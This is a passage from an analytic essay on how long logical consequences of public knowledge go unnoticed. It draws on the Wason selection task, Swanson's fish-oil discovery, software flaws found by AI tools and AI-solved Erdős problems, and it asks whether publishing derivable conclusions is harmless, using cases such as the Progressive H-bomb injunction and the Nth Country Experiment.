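Pettigrew deals with a mild form of this problem, in which a person has credences in related statements. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 in each of two lemmas but none in their conjunction, and the $4 bet is on both being true. If she understands "and", her credences fit any probability from 0.6 to 0.8 for the conjunction, so finding out whether both lemmas are true is worth between 80 cents and $1.60 to her. Pettigrew says she must do the calculation if it is worth more than it costs on every assignment of probabilities that fits her credences. Three inferences cost 75 cents, so she must do the calculation if it takes three. Five cost $1.25, which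 is worth paying on some assignments but not on others, so a calculation that takes five does not meet this condition. If she has fewer credences, more assignments fit them, and it is harder to show that she ought to have thought further.

A reasoner can estimate the value of searching for a consequence even if it has not occurred to her. In Elga and Rayo's model, Watson may think that a part of Moriarty's sentence he has not yet examined is likely to give him an insight, and that a happy childhood memory is unlikely to, without knowing what the insight will be. Likewise, an editor can decide to spend another hour on a manuscript because each previous hour turned up three mistakes, although she cannot name the mistakes she expects to find.

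This works well when the person knows where to look and has some record of earlier searches. The sentence is in front of Watson, and its parts are easy to pick out. Frege was in a much worse position in 1902. He could have set aside a month to look for contradictions in his system, but he believed it was sound, so he would have expected little from the search. He also had no list of places to look.

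Under Elga and Rayo's outside standard, a thought can have a value even if it has not occurred to the person. Otherwise, they could not assess Watson's decision to attend to a new part of the sentence. But the value comes from the credences he has beforehand. If those credences give him no reason to look there, he is not irrational to look elsewhere, however valuable the discovery would have been.

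### Derivations of unknown length

Hacking's limit of six inferences is useful only to someone who can tell roughly how many she will need. Suppose the bettor thinks the calculation is equally likely to take two inferences or twelve. The average is seven, which would cost $1.75. The answer is worth only $1.60 to her, so she should not commit herself to finishing. But she can make two inferences for 50 cents and then decide again. There is a one-half chance that they settle the matter, in which case her position is worth $2.40. If they don't, she should stop and bet as before, which is worth 80 cents, because the other ten inferences would cost $2.50. This plan is worth $1.60 on average, or $1.10 after subtracting the 50 cents, which is better than the 80 cents she expects if she never starts.

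Elga and Rayo treat thinking as a series of choices about what to attend to next. The value of each step has to include the value of the later steps it makes possible. If the bettor considered only what she would learn from the first inference by itself, she might see no value in it and never begin even a short, profitable calculation.

Deciding step by step does not protect her from bad estimates. Suppose that after six inferences she wrongly believes that two more will be enough. She cannot recover the $1.50 she has spent, so spending another 50 cents to gain $1.60 seems worthwhile. She may make the same mistake after eight inferences, and again after ten. Each decision is sensible given what she believes at the time, but together they cost her more than the answer is worth.

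She can do better by treating the delay as evidence. A calculation that has already taken twice as long as she expected is probably harder than she thought, so she should raise her estimate of what remains. But no method of estimation will be reliable in every case. For the logic of "all" and "some", no program can calculate, for every statement, an upper limit on the length of the proof it would need if it were a logical truth. Such a program would let us decide whether any statement was a logical truth by searching all the proofs up to that limit, and Church and Turing showed that no program can decide this for every statement.

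### What will other people work out?

Moriarty's other scheme, the bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true, depends on predicting how much Watson will think. Suppose Watson initially gives the sentence a credence of 0.5. Taking the bet at once seems worth £45 to him, while working out whether the sentence is true before deciding seems worth £47.50. He expects to gain only £2.50 by thinking, so Moriarty has some reason to hope for a snap decision. An insurer offered a thousand bets on the same sentence would expect to gain £2,500 by working it out first, and could afford to hire a logician to do it.

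The amount of work a derivation takes also varies from person to person. An experienced logician might see the contradiction in seconds, and someone with suitable software could find it with almost no effort. If Bell's story is true, Cole worked on Sundays for three years to factor one number. Someone who valued the result only in money would not have predicted this. To predict what a person will work out, we need to know what she cares about and what she expects to find, and the answer may be worth much more or less to her than she expects.

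Even if a consequence is useful and easy to derive, a reasoner won't work it out if she doesn't think of looking for it. The stuck crossword solver needs "dreamt" and could check it with almost no effort, but according to her access table, she can't recall the word until someone mentions it. Drawing attention to a question can therefore lead other people to the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an attention hazard when it increases the risk of harm.

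Someone who has already found a consequence may expect others to find it sooner than they will. She knows which premises to combine and that combining them will lead to something useful, so the derivation looks short and obviously worthwhile. A person who has the same premises but no reason to connect them may never begin.

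## How long do consequences of public knowledge go unnoticed?

People can miss a consequence even when they have all the information they need to derive it. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known demonstration of this in the 1960s, and researchers have since published more than 300 experiments on it. Scientists and programmers also miss consequences, sometimes for decades, but it is much harder to say how often.

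### Four cards

Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a D, some other letter, a 3 and a 7. The participant must choose only the cards she needs to turn over to find out whether every card of the four with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. She must turn over the D, because it may not have a 3 on the back, and the 7, because a D on the back would make the rule false. She does not need to turn over the 3, because the rule allows any letter behind it.

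Most people choose the D alone, or the D and the 3. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments and sorted them by the kind of rule:

| Cards chosen | Abstract rules (104 experiments) | Everyday rules (44) | Rules about what people may do (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
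| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

For the everyday rules and the rules about behaviour, the letters and numbers stand for the corresponding cards. The percentages leave out people who made some other choice, so they overstate how many succeeded. In one experiment with 351 participants, about 6 per cent of the whole group chose the correct pair.

The step that people miss is very short. If every D has a 3 behind it, then a card with a 7 has no D behind it, so the 7 is worth checking. The number of steps cannot explain why the results vary so much with the content. One of the rules about behaviour, that a person drinking beer must be over 19, has the same form as the card rule, but people find it much easier to see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The comparison isn't perfect, because this version asks who might be breaking a rule, while the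 original asks whether a rule is true. It still suggests that the number of inferences is a poor guide to how hard a conclusion is to derive.

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people who choose the 3 may be following a sensible habit. For instance, examining patients is a more efficient way to test whether a rare gene causes a rare disease than examining everyone who is healthy. This may explain why people choose the 3, but the instructions limit the rule to four cards, and nothing on the back of the 3 could show that the rule is false.

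Ragni and colleagues favour a different explanation, which Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird first proposed in 1970. People begin with the cards that the rule mentions, and only some of them go on to ask which cards could refute it. If so, whether a person chooses one card should depend on which others they choose. To test this, Ragni's team simulated each experiment 10,000 times, with each card chosen independently at the rate the real participants had chosen it. They compared the entropy of the real and simulated choices, which measures how hard the combinations are to predict. In the experiment with 351 people, the real choices had an entropy of 2.8 bits, while the simulations averaged 3.13 and none was as low as 2.8.

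David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer dispute this account. According to the abstract of their *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), the model often fails to fit the data, and different settings can fit the same data equally well. Both sides accept that people leave out the 7, but they disagree about why.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird published a fuller version of their meta-analysis in 2018. Its abstract, reproduced in Khemlani's *50 years of the selection task* (2018), adds that people switched to looking for counterexamples when they repeated the task and received feedback. Like the crossword solver who recognised "dreamt" as soon as somebody mentioned it, these people could make the inference but needed a prompt.

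### Fish oil and cold fingers

In medicine, a consequence can go unnoticed because nobody has read both halves of the argument. In the mid-1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found two groups of articles that together suggested fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold reduces blood flow to the fingers and turns them white or blue. One group, of 25 articles, showed that fish oil in the diet causes certain changes in the blood, such as lower viscosity. The other, of 34 articles, concerned how similar changes might help people with the syndrome. The two groups did not cite each other, so a reader who followed the references in one would not have found the other.

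Swanson published the medical argument in 1986. It ran as follows:

1. Fish oil causes certain changes in the blood.
2. Changes of this kind might relieve Raynaud's syndrome.
3. So fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome.

Nobody had proposed this hypothesis before, as Swanson later noted. He called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

Swanson's discovery was a plausible inference, not a deduction. Both premises could be true and fish oil still be useless, because it might change the blood too little or have another effect that cancelled the benefit. Similarly, seawater is mostly water, and water relieves thirst, but drinking seawater makes thirst worse. An underived consequence in the strict sense is certain if its premises are, whereas Swanson's discovery only gave doctors a good reason to run an experiment.

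Doctors at Albany Medical College soon ran a double-blind trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes how they randomly assigned 32 patients to take either fish oil or olive oil, with the fish-oil group taking 12 capsules a day. Neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking which. In a letter to a journal of information science, Swanson reported the doctors' conclusion that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the spasms in their blood vessels. He took this as support for his view that new knowledge can come from logically related literatures whose researchers ignore each other's work.

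One trial with 32 patients is modest support for a treatment. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still describes the evidence for supplements such as fish oil as preliminary and applicable mainly to people who have Raynaud's without another underlying illness. But the case for Swanson's method is stronger than the case for the treatment, because the method was meant to find hypotheses worth testing and it found one.

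It is hard to say how long the connection had gone unnoticed. The delay begins only when the last necessary premise appears in print, and because dozens of articles support the two premises, there is no obvious date when the case became strong enough. It is also unclear who failed to draw the inference, since perhaps no doctor knew both premises, even though both were in the medical literature.

### Flaws in public code

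With software, it is easier to tell when a consequence could first have been derived. A program's text, the rules of its programming language and the system it runs on together determine what it will do with a given input. If the program has a flaw, a careful enough reader could have found it on the day the text appeared. Because anyone may read open-source software, programmers often hope that its flaws will not last long.

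Some consequences of public knowledge go unnoticed for many years. Jafar Akhoundali, a doctoral student at Leiden University, found flawed code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The earliest version he found dated from 2010, and programmers around the world had used the code since then. According to Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025), nothing seemed wrong with it at first glance.

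In 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reported a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 23 years in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. He found it by using an AI programming tool to search the code. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) stresses how little supervision the tool needed. Carlini more or less gave it the code and asked where the flaws were.

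OpenSSL, which protects much of internet traffic, is a similar case. On 27 January 2026 its developers announced twelve flaws, all of which the company AISLE had found with AI tools. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), the company's own account, explains that people choose which software to examine and oversee the system but leave the search to the machine. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* that some of these flaws had gone undetected for decades.

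A flaw's age is poor evidence of how hard it was to find. Millions of people use the Linux kernel without reading it, and most of those who do read it are trying to add something or fix a known fault. They have little reason to scrutinize old code that seems to work. A flaw may therefore survive for 23 years because it is hard to see, or because hardly anyone has looked. In Carlini's case, at least, the difficulty was probably real, since he described finding such flaws as very hard and said that he had never found one of this kind before he had the tool.

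### Putting a price on a proof

In mathematics, researchers can measure how much work a derivation takes under more controlled conditions, because they can fix the questions, the budget and the standard of proof in advance. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes such an experiment. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Epoch gave each of five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model succeeded only if it produced a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

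OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, including the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, which Erdős posed in 1931.

That problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is 7 rather than 8. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be in a set of n numbers. The powers of 2 give 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ, and the best construction before 2026 reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. He conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise Astra's disproof, which shows that for any such fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below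 it. The answer had followed from ordinary mathematics for 95 years, and the two successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384.

These prices exclude failed attempts. Including them, the total was over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Luck also played a part. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts but two others in only one attempt out of three. If it has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, it will fail three attempts in a row about 30 per cent of the time, so a few failures do not show that it cannot solve the problem. However, it failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, which would be almost impossible if it had a one-in-three chance on every one.

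Requiring a Lean proof may make the consequences look more expensive to find than they are. When another OpenAI model disproved a famous geometry conjecture of Erdős's, the argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

Later results came quickly, and by 29 October 2026 people and machines had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published together on 6 October. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

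Independent checking has lagged behind. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) counted three withdrawn manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating the claim that one agent solved these problems from a single prompt as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. The reported three hours of computing would also mean much less if people had guided the model.

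Even a Lean proof can leave questions open. In September OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the flow of fluids, with a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but readers cannot rely on the paper to explain the solution. Similarly, Adamczewski and Bloom write that Astra's five results are almost certainly correct but that mathematicians have only begun to absorb them.

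Some of the machines' results resemble Swanson's discovery. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's proofs combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. One of the mathematicians behind the 2019 paper called the result both creative and elementary. The ideas had been in print for years, and here combining them produced a proof, not just a hypothesis to test.

### The missing denominator

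Everyone in Wason's task gets the same problem, and the experimenter counts both failures and successes. Science and software have no similar count. Somebody eventually found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 23 years, but we do not know how many flaws of the same age remain undiscovered.

Suppose 1,000 consequences become available on the same day. People draw 900 of them within a week and do not record when. They draw another 50 over the next ten years and 10 more after at least twenty years, and nobody ever draws the remaining 40. If only the 10 make the news, a newspaper reader will conclude that consequences usually go unnoticed for decades, although people drew 900 of the 1,000 within a week. But the average delay for all the consequences that people did draw would be too short, because it would leave out the 40 with the longest delays.

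Quick derivations leave little trace. A programmer who sees a mistake before releasing her code corrects it, so it never appears in a list of flaws. A doctor who connects two articles she read in one afternoon may mention the idea in a sentence of her next paper, without saying that it had been available for only a day. Long delays attract attention, so a collection of famous cases will greatly exaggerate the typical delay.

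The recorded delay may also be wrong. A flaw that nobody reported for 15 years may have been noticed earlier by someone who kept quiet in order to exploit it. A result can also be published and still be overlooked. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" in his catalogue meant only that he did not know of a solution. Mathematicians had already published the solutions GPT-5 found, and the difficulty was in locating them, since Bloom had missed them.

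Selection also distorts the evidence about machines. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". They add that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and forgotten, and that their solutions needed only small changes to familiar methods. The age of such a problem mostly reflects a lack of interest in it. Another team ran a program on all 353 Erdős statements then in a public Lean collection, and the program settled nine, or about 2.5 per cent.

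Choosing the problems beforehand, as Epoch did, fixes the denominator but does not make the sample typical. Bloom's 68 problems were still unsolved after decades of work, during which mathematicians had solved the easier ones on the list. The 17 solutions that followed within three months are atypical in the other direction, because they reflect an unusual concentration of effort and computing power on famous questions. We therefore cannot use either the decades or the three months to estimate how long a new consequence of this year's mathematics will go unnoticed.

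Comparing independent searches can sometimes give an estimate of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose two teams examine the same program. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team therefore found a quarter of the flaws the first team found. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60 in total, and the two teams have found 30 of them. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are easier to see than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. It could be far too low if the teams use similar methods, because a flaw that neither method can detect doesn't affect the counts.

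## Is publishing an argument harmless if its premises were already public?

A coin club's newsletter reports that Mr Lee keeps a valuable collection in his house. The local paper has mentioned that he lives alone, and his own travel blog makes it clear that he is abroad until Sunday. A neighbour puts these facts together and posts online that the coins are in a house whose only occupant is away until Sunday. When Mr Lee complains, she replies that she has told nobody anything new. Her defence runs as follows:

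1. The premises are public.
2. The conclusion follows from them.
3. Whoever has the premises has the conclusion.
4. Nobody can give people what they already have.
5. So publishing the conclusion gives nobody anything, and it can do no harm.

Premise 3 is logical omniscience, the assumption that every reader knows everything that follows from what she has read. This is false of burglars, as it was of Frege. Also, if people already knew every consequence of public premises, publishing a proof or a safety warning would be useless as well as harmless. Someone who wants arguments published because others learn from them therefore cannot also rely on premise 3.

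Premise 1 also has a gap. "Public" usually means that anyone could find the information, but premise 3 is about people who have found it. A burglar may follow the travel blog and never open the newsletter, just as a doctor in Swanson's case may have read about fish oil but not about Raynaud's syndrome.

A more careful neighbour would replace premise 3 with the claim that anyone likely to misuse the conclusion could derive it with almost no effort. This is sometimes true, but it is an empirical claim about particular people, and logic cannot establish it. It depends on what the local burglars read, how well they reason and how much time they have. Even if the derivation is very easy, a burglar, like the stuck crossword solver, may never think of the answer. The neighbour's argument works only if all of these people would have drawn the conclusion before Sunday. Even if a professional thief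 would have worked it out in five minutes, it may still be harmful to tell an opportunist who would not.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Since a hazard in this sense is only a risk, one can exist even if no harm ever follows, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out. Three of Bostrom's categories concern the form that the information takes:

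- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon or the code for Mr Lee's burglar alarm.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the idea of using travel blogs to find empty houses. A capable person can fill in the rest. Merely learning that something is possible may encourage her to try.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent idea or piece of data, even when it is already known and in print.

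The last category bears directly on the neighbour's defence. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so someone who wants to do it has to search for a good one. Suppose a burglar needs an hour to investigate each of 1,000 houses, and only Mr Lee's is worth robbing. Searching in random order would take him about 500 hours on average, but after the neighbour's post it takes him one. Bostrom concludes that further discussion of an idea can do harm even if the idea is already public. His argument assumes limited reasoners, because a logically omniscient burglar with access to the same sources would already have ranked every house.

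Some people who write about catastrophic risks argue instead that discussing what is already public is not hazardous. They add that drawing attention to a topic does little harm if it already gets plenty, and that an idea a non-expert thought of in a day is probably obvious to experts.

The point about attention is a good one, since another article on a famous danger tells hardly anyone where to look. But this makes the hazard depend on how many people are thinking about the idea now, and a published idea can go unnoticed for decades. The point about experts is weaker because, even if it is right about them, the person most likely to misuse an idea may not be an expert, and newcomers sometimes connect things that specialists keep apart.

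### How much time does publication save?

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that people who might misuse a conclusion would derive it independently at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that none of them has derived it after t years is then e^(−rt), and the average wait is the sum of these chances over all future time:

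∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r

If someone publishes the conclusion today, they have it today. Publication therefore advances their discovery by 1/r years on average:

| Rate r per year | Average advance | Chance of no derivation within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 month | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 61% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 95% |

The neighbour's original argument treats r as infinite, and her revised argument only requires it to be large. Nobody knows r. If a rate of 12 and a rate of 0.05 seem equally likely, the average advance is about ten years. Averaging the two rates first would wrongly give an advance of only two months.

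Under the model, if a conclusion's premises have been in print for years and nobody has stated it, the long silence suggests that the rate is low and that publication would save a great deal of time. If the rate were 12, somebody would almost certainly have derived the conclusion within the first year. This counts against the argument, which people often make, that a conclusion must be harmless because its premises have been public for so long. The inference has a weakness, because a person who meant to misuse the conclusion would have kept quiet about deriving it.

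Defenders gain time too, and if they would have derived the conclusion at the same rate, they gain the same amount. Suppose that attackers and defenders would each find a certain flaw in a program at a rate of 0.5 per year. Attackers can use it at once, while defenders need a month to repair it. Someone who has just found the flaw has these options:

| What she does | Average time attackers can use the flaw |
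|---|---|
| Publishes it | 1 month |
| Tells nobody | 12.5 months |
| Tells only the defenders | Less than a day |

If she tells nobody, there is an even chance that the attackers find the flaw first. They can then use it for 25 months on average, because the defenders take two years to find it and a month to repair it. If she tells the defenders, the attackers have about a 4 per cent chance of finding it during the month of repairs. Programmers who find flaws in other people's software often tell the owner first, and publish only after the owner has had time to act.

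Publishing is better than silence here only because the flaw can be fixed. If it couldn't be, publishing would let attackers exploit it two years earlier, and defenders could do nothing with the extra time.

Real rates jump when someone invents a better tool, but the model treats them as constant. It also assumes that deriving the conclusion is what delays people. If a project's design takes three years to work out, its factory takes five years to build, and both can proceed at once, publishing the design saves no time.

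### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. The judge's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), describes both sides' positions. The magazine's lawyers argued that the article contained only public domain data that any diligent seeker could find. The government disputed this, and also argued that it would not settle the case even if true. It said the court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one, because the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time.

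Judge Warren granted the government an injunction on 26 March, mainly because he thought premise 1 was false. He found ideas in the article that he did not find in the public literature, and the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that they were not there. The case is therefore not a clean test of the argument.

But Warren also rejected premise 3. He wrote that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed expertise to tell what was relevant and had to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. Warren observed that what a person like Taylor can work out without any secrets "may not be obvious to others not so equipped or motivated". He also cited French physicists who left an elementary point out of an equation in the late 1930s, and no nuclear physicist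 noticed the omission for about a year.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. The magazine's side argued that other countries would eventually have the bomb anyway. Warren answered that time can matter a great deal, which is the same point as the 1/r in the model.

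One of his arguments is weaker. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, and took this as a sign that the information was not easy to obtain. But most countries lacked the industry he had just described, and many did not want such a weapon. The small number of countries with the bomb is therefore poor evidence of how hard the ideas were to find, just as a software flaw's age is poor evidence of how hard it was to spot.

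*The United States vs. The Progressive* contains statements from experts who disagreed about whether the article's contents could be derived from public knowledge. One said the article seemed to contain nothing that one would not arrive at from well-known physical principles. Another said the public material did not "compel the derivation" of everything in it. Both could be nearly right, if a determined specialist would have derived the contents and most readers would not. Warren also found that public sources suggested several possible designs and that none correctly described the one the United States used. If so, premise 2 fails as well, because readers could not have deduced from those sources which design was the American one.

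In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because two secret reports containing the key ideas had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Warren held that the reports were not in the public domain because the government had declassified them by mistake, although he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them. The magazine also cited newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the same ideas. Warren considered these too speculative to matter, and distinguished specifying the key concepts from mentioning many that might or might not be important. This distinction makes sense for limited readers, who would have to test one suggestion after another. But his ruling about the library reports works only as a rule about what the government has officially released, because it is hard to defend as a claim about who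 had access to them.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at another national laboratory then wrote to a senator and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to. The government dropped the case, an appeal court cancelled the injunction, and Morland's article appeared in November.

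Hansen produced the account in his letter within months, but that is weak evidence of how soon anyone would have rediscovered it if the government had not sued. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, describes a dispute over where he got it. The government suspected that scientists had leaked secrets, while one person quoted in the report suggested that any mistakes Hansen shared with Morland could come from their use of the same public materials. Even if he worked only from those materials, he knew from the lawsuit that there was something to find.

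### Three physicists at Livermore

An earlier experiment at the American nuclear weapons design laboratory in Livermore, California, tested whether a few capable physicists with no experience of such weapons could design one from unclassified sources. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates it from May 1964 to April 1967. National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the project.

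The laboratory recruited two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and a third joined later when one of them was leaving. They had to avoid all contact with secret information. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The managers expected the work to take a year, but it took about three, and the physicists put in roughly three person-years in total. They learned afterwards that their design would have worked.

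This result supports premise 2 for the kind of weapon they designed, because public sources were enough. It counts heavily against premise 3, because three clever people with a good library and a computer, working part-time, needed about three years to get from the premises to the conclusion. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not. The first explosion had revealed this to the rest of the world, and it counts as an idea under Bostrom's definitions.

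We also can't assume that anyone likely to misuse the conclusion could easily derive it. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that any three physicists could have produced the design, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. A government could have hired people as good, but a small criminal group probably could not. Publishing the design might therefore save the government some months but give the group something it would never have worked out. The National Security Archive stresses, however, that nuclear material remains the hardest thing to obtain, and where that is so, publishing a design may not bring anyone closer to a weapon.

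American law treated the physicists' reasoning as secret. They needed security clearances before they began, because any design information would be classified as soon as they produced it. The reviewers who released the records decades later also removed the list of public sources the physicists had read. Removing the list makes sense if the hard part is knowing which sources to read, although on the neighbour's argument it would be pointless, since anyone can read them.

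### Compilations and obscure records

American rules on secrecy allow for the same possibility in ordinary government work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), a rule for the space agency NASA, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items on two conditions:

1. Together, the items reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for secrecy.
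2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

For example, a base might publish its canteen orders, staff holidays and road closures. None of these alone gives the date of a secret visit, but someone who compares them may be able to work it out. A logically omniscient reader who had seen all three would already know the date, so making the collection secret would keep nothing from her. The rule is useful only because most readers will not have seen all the items or will not compare them.

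Classifying compilations of unclassified items is controversial. *Classification of Compilations of Information* notes that it might seem obvious that such compilations should not be secret, and that secrecy has drawbacks, so officials should classify only what they can keep from an adversary. Some specialists would instead classify the particular items that reveal the secret. This works better if those items are not yet public, because anyone who can obtain the items can rebuild the compilation. But the same item may be harmless in most combinations, and an official would have to be nearly omniscient to foresee them all. The rule has practical importance, since the head of the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

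Privacy law has a similar idea called practical obscurity. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold a man's rap sheet, its summary of his arrests and convictions, from journalists who had requested it. Much of the information in a rap sheet is on public record in some courthouse or police station, but the Court reasoned that scattered records that someone might find after a diligent search are very different from a single computerised summary. Most of the work in this case is finding the premises, and very little inference remains once someone has them all. This obscurity disappears as records go online, even if nobody publishes a new fact.

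Hartzog argues in *The Public Information Fallacy* that "public" has no settled meaning in law. It can mean accessible to anyone, widely known, not private, or designated as public by an authority. He gives the example of Danish researchers who in 2016 released data on nearly 70,000 users of a dating website, including answers about drug use and sexual preferences. They took no steps to hide the users' identities. When people objected, one of the researchers replied that the data was already public.

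This is the neighbour's defence again, and it shifts the meaning of "public" from available to known. Anyone with an account could look up a user's answers, but hardly anyone knew them, and nobody could search 70,000 people at once. Judge Warren shifted the meaning in the opposite direction when he held that reports on an open library shelf were not in the public domain. He relied on their official designation, while the magazine's lawyers relied on the fact that people could read them.

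### How patent law grades derivations

Courts that decide whether to uphold a patent regularly have to judge how hard a consequence of public knowledge was to reach. In the United States an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious, when she applied, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told judges to settle three matters before they answer this question:

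1. What did earlier publications and products contain?
2. How does the invention differ from them?
3. How much skill did people in the field ordinarily have?

Judges may also look at indirect evidence, such as whether others had long wanted a solution and failed to find one.

In patent law, courts presume that the person of ordinary skill knows every relevant publication, however obscure, but has only ordinary ability to draw conclusions from them. If courts also presumed that she was logically omniscient, almost nothing that followed from existing knowledge could be patented.

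When courts decide whether an invention was obvious, they also ask whether a skilled person would have combined the known parts, not only whether she could have. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court held that combining an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor was obvious. Both parts were known, and a skilled designer at the time would have had a reason to put them together and would have seen how. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the Court upheld a patent on a battery whose components were also all known. Experts had doubted that the battery would work, and earlier publications would have discouraged people from trying the combination.

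Patent law's obviousness test is the best existing model for grading an argument's derivability, because it takes into account who the reader is, what she has to start from and whether she would have a reason to look. It would need several changes before it could be used to judge whether publication is harmful. The relevant reader is the person likely to misuse the conclusion, who may have far more or far less than ordinary skill. It would also be wrong to presume that she has read everything, since that ignores the obscurity that protects Mr Lee and the users of the dating site. And a court only has to decide whether an invention was obvious, while someone considering publication needs to know how many months or years it would save an attacker.

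Hindsight makes the step look short, both to a judge who has seen the finished invention and to the neighbour who says that anyone could have worked it out. In patent cases, evidence that others tried and failed helps correct for this. Such evidence is harder to get for dangerous ideas, because people who fail to find a way of doing harm rarely report it.

### The case for openness

None of this shows that people should usually keep their conclusions to themselves. Many consequences of public knowledge are useful, and publishing them can do good for the same reason that publishing others can do harm. There are also specific reasons to publish a conclusion that someone might misuse.

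One reason to publish a potentially harmful argument is that others may soon rediscover it and publish it with less care. If rediscovery is likely, a cautious author gains little by waiting and loses the chance to present the idea together with a remedy. But this reason can mislead when several people have reached the same conclusion. Suppose that publishing it would be a mistake, and that each of ten people independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives each of the ten a reason to consult the others first. It also means that an author who expects somebody to publish the argument anyway is partly predicting a mistake by her own group.

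Publication also exposes arguments to scrutiny. Russell could find the contradiction in Frege's system because Frege had published it. If someone wrongly concludes that a medicine or a bridge is dangerous and tells only a few friends, they may believe it for years, when one informed reader could have corrected them.

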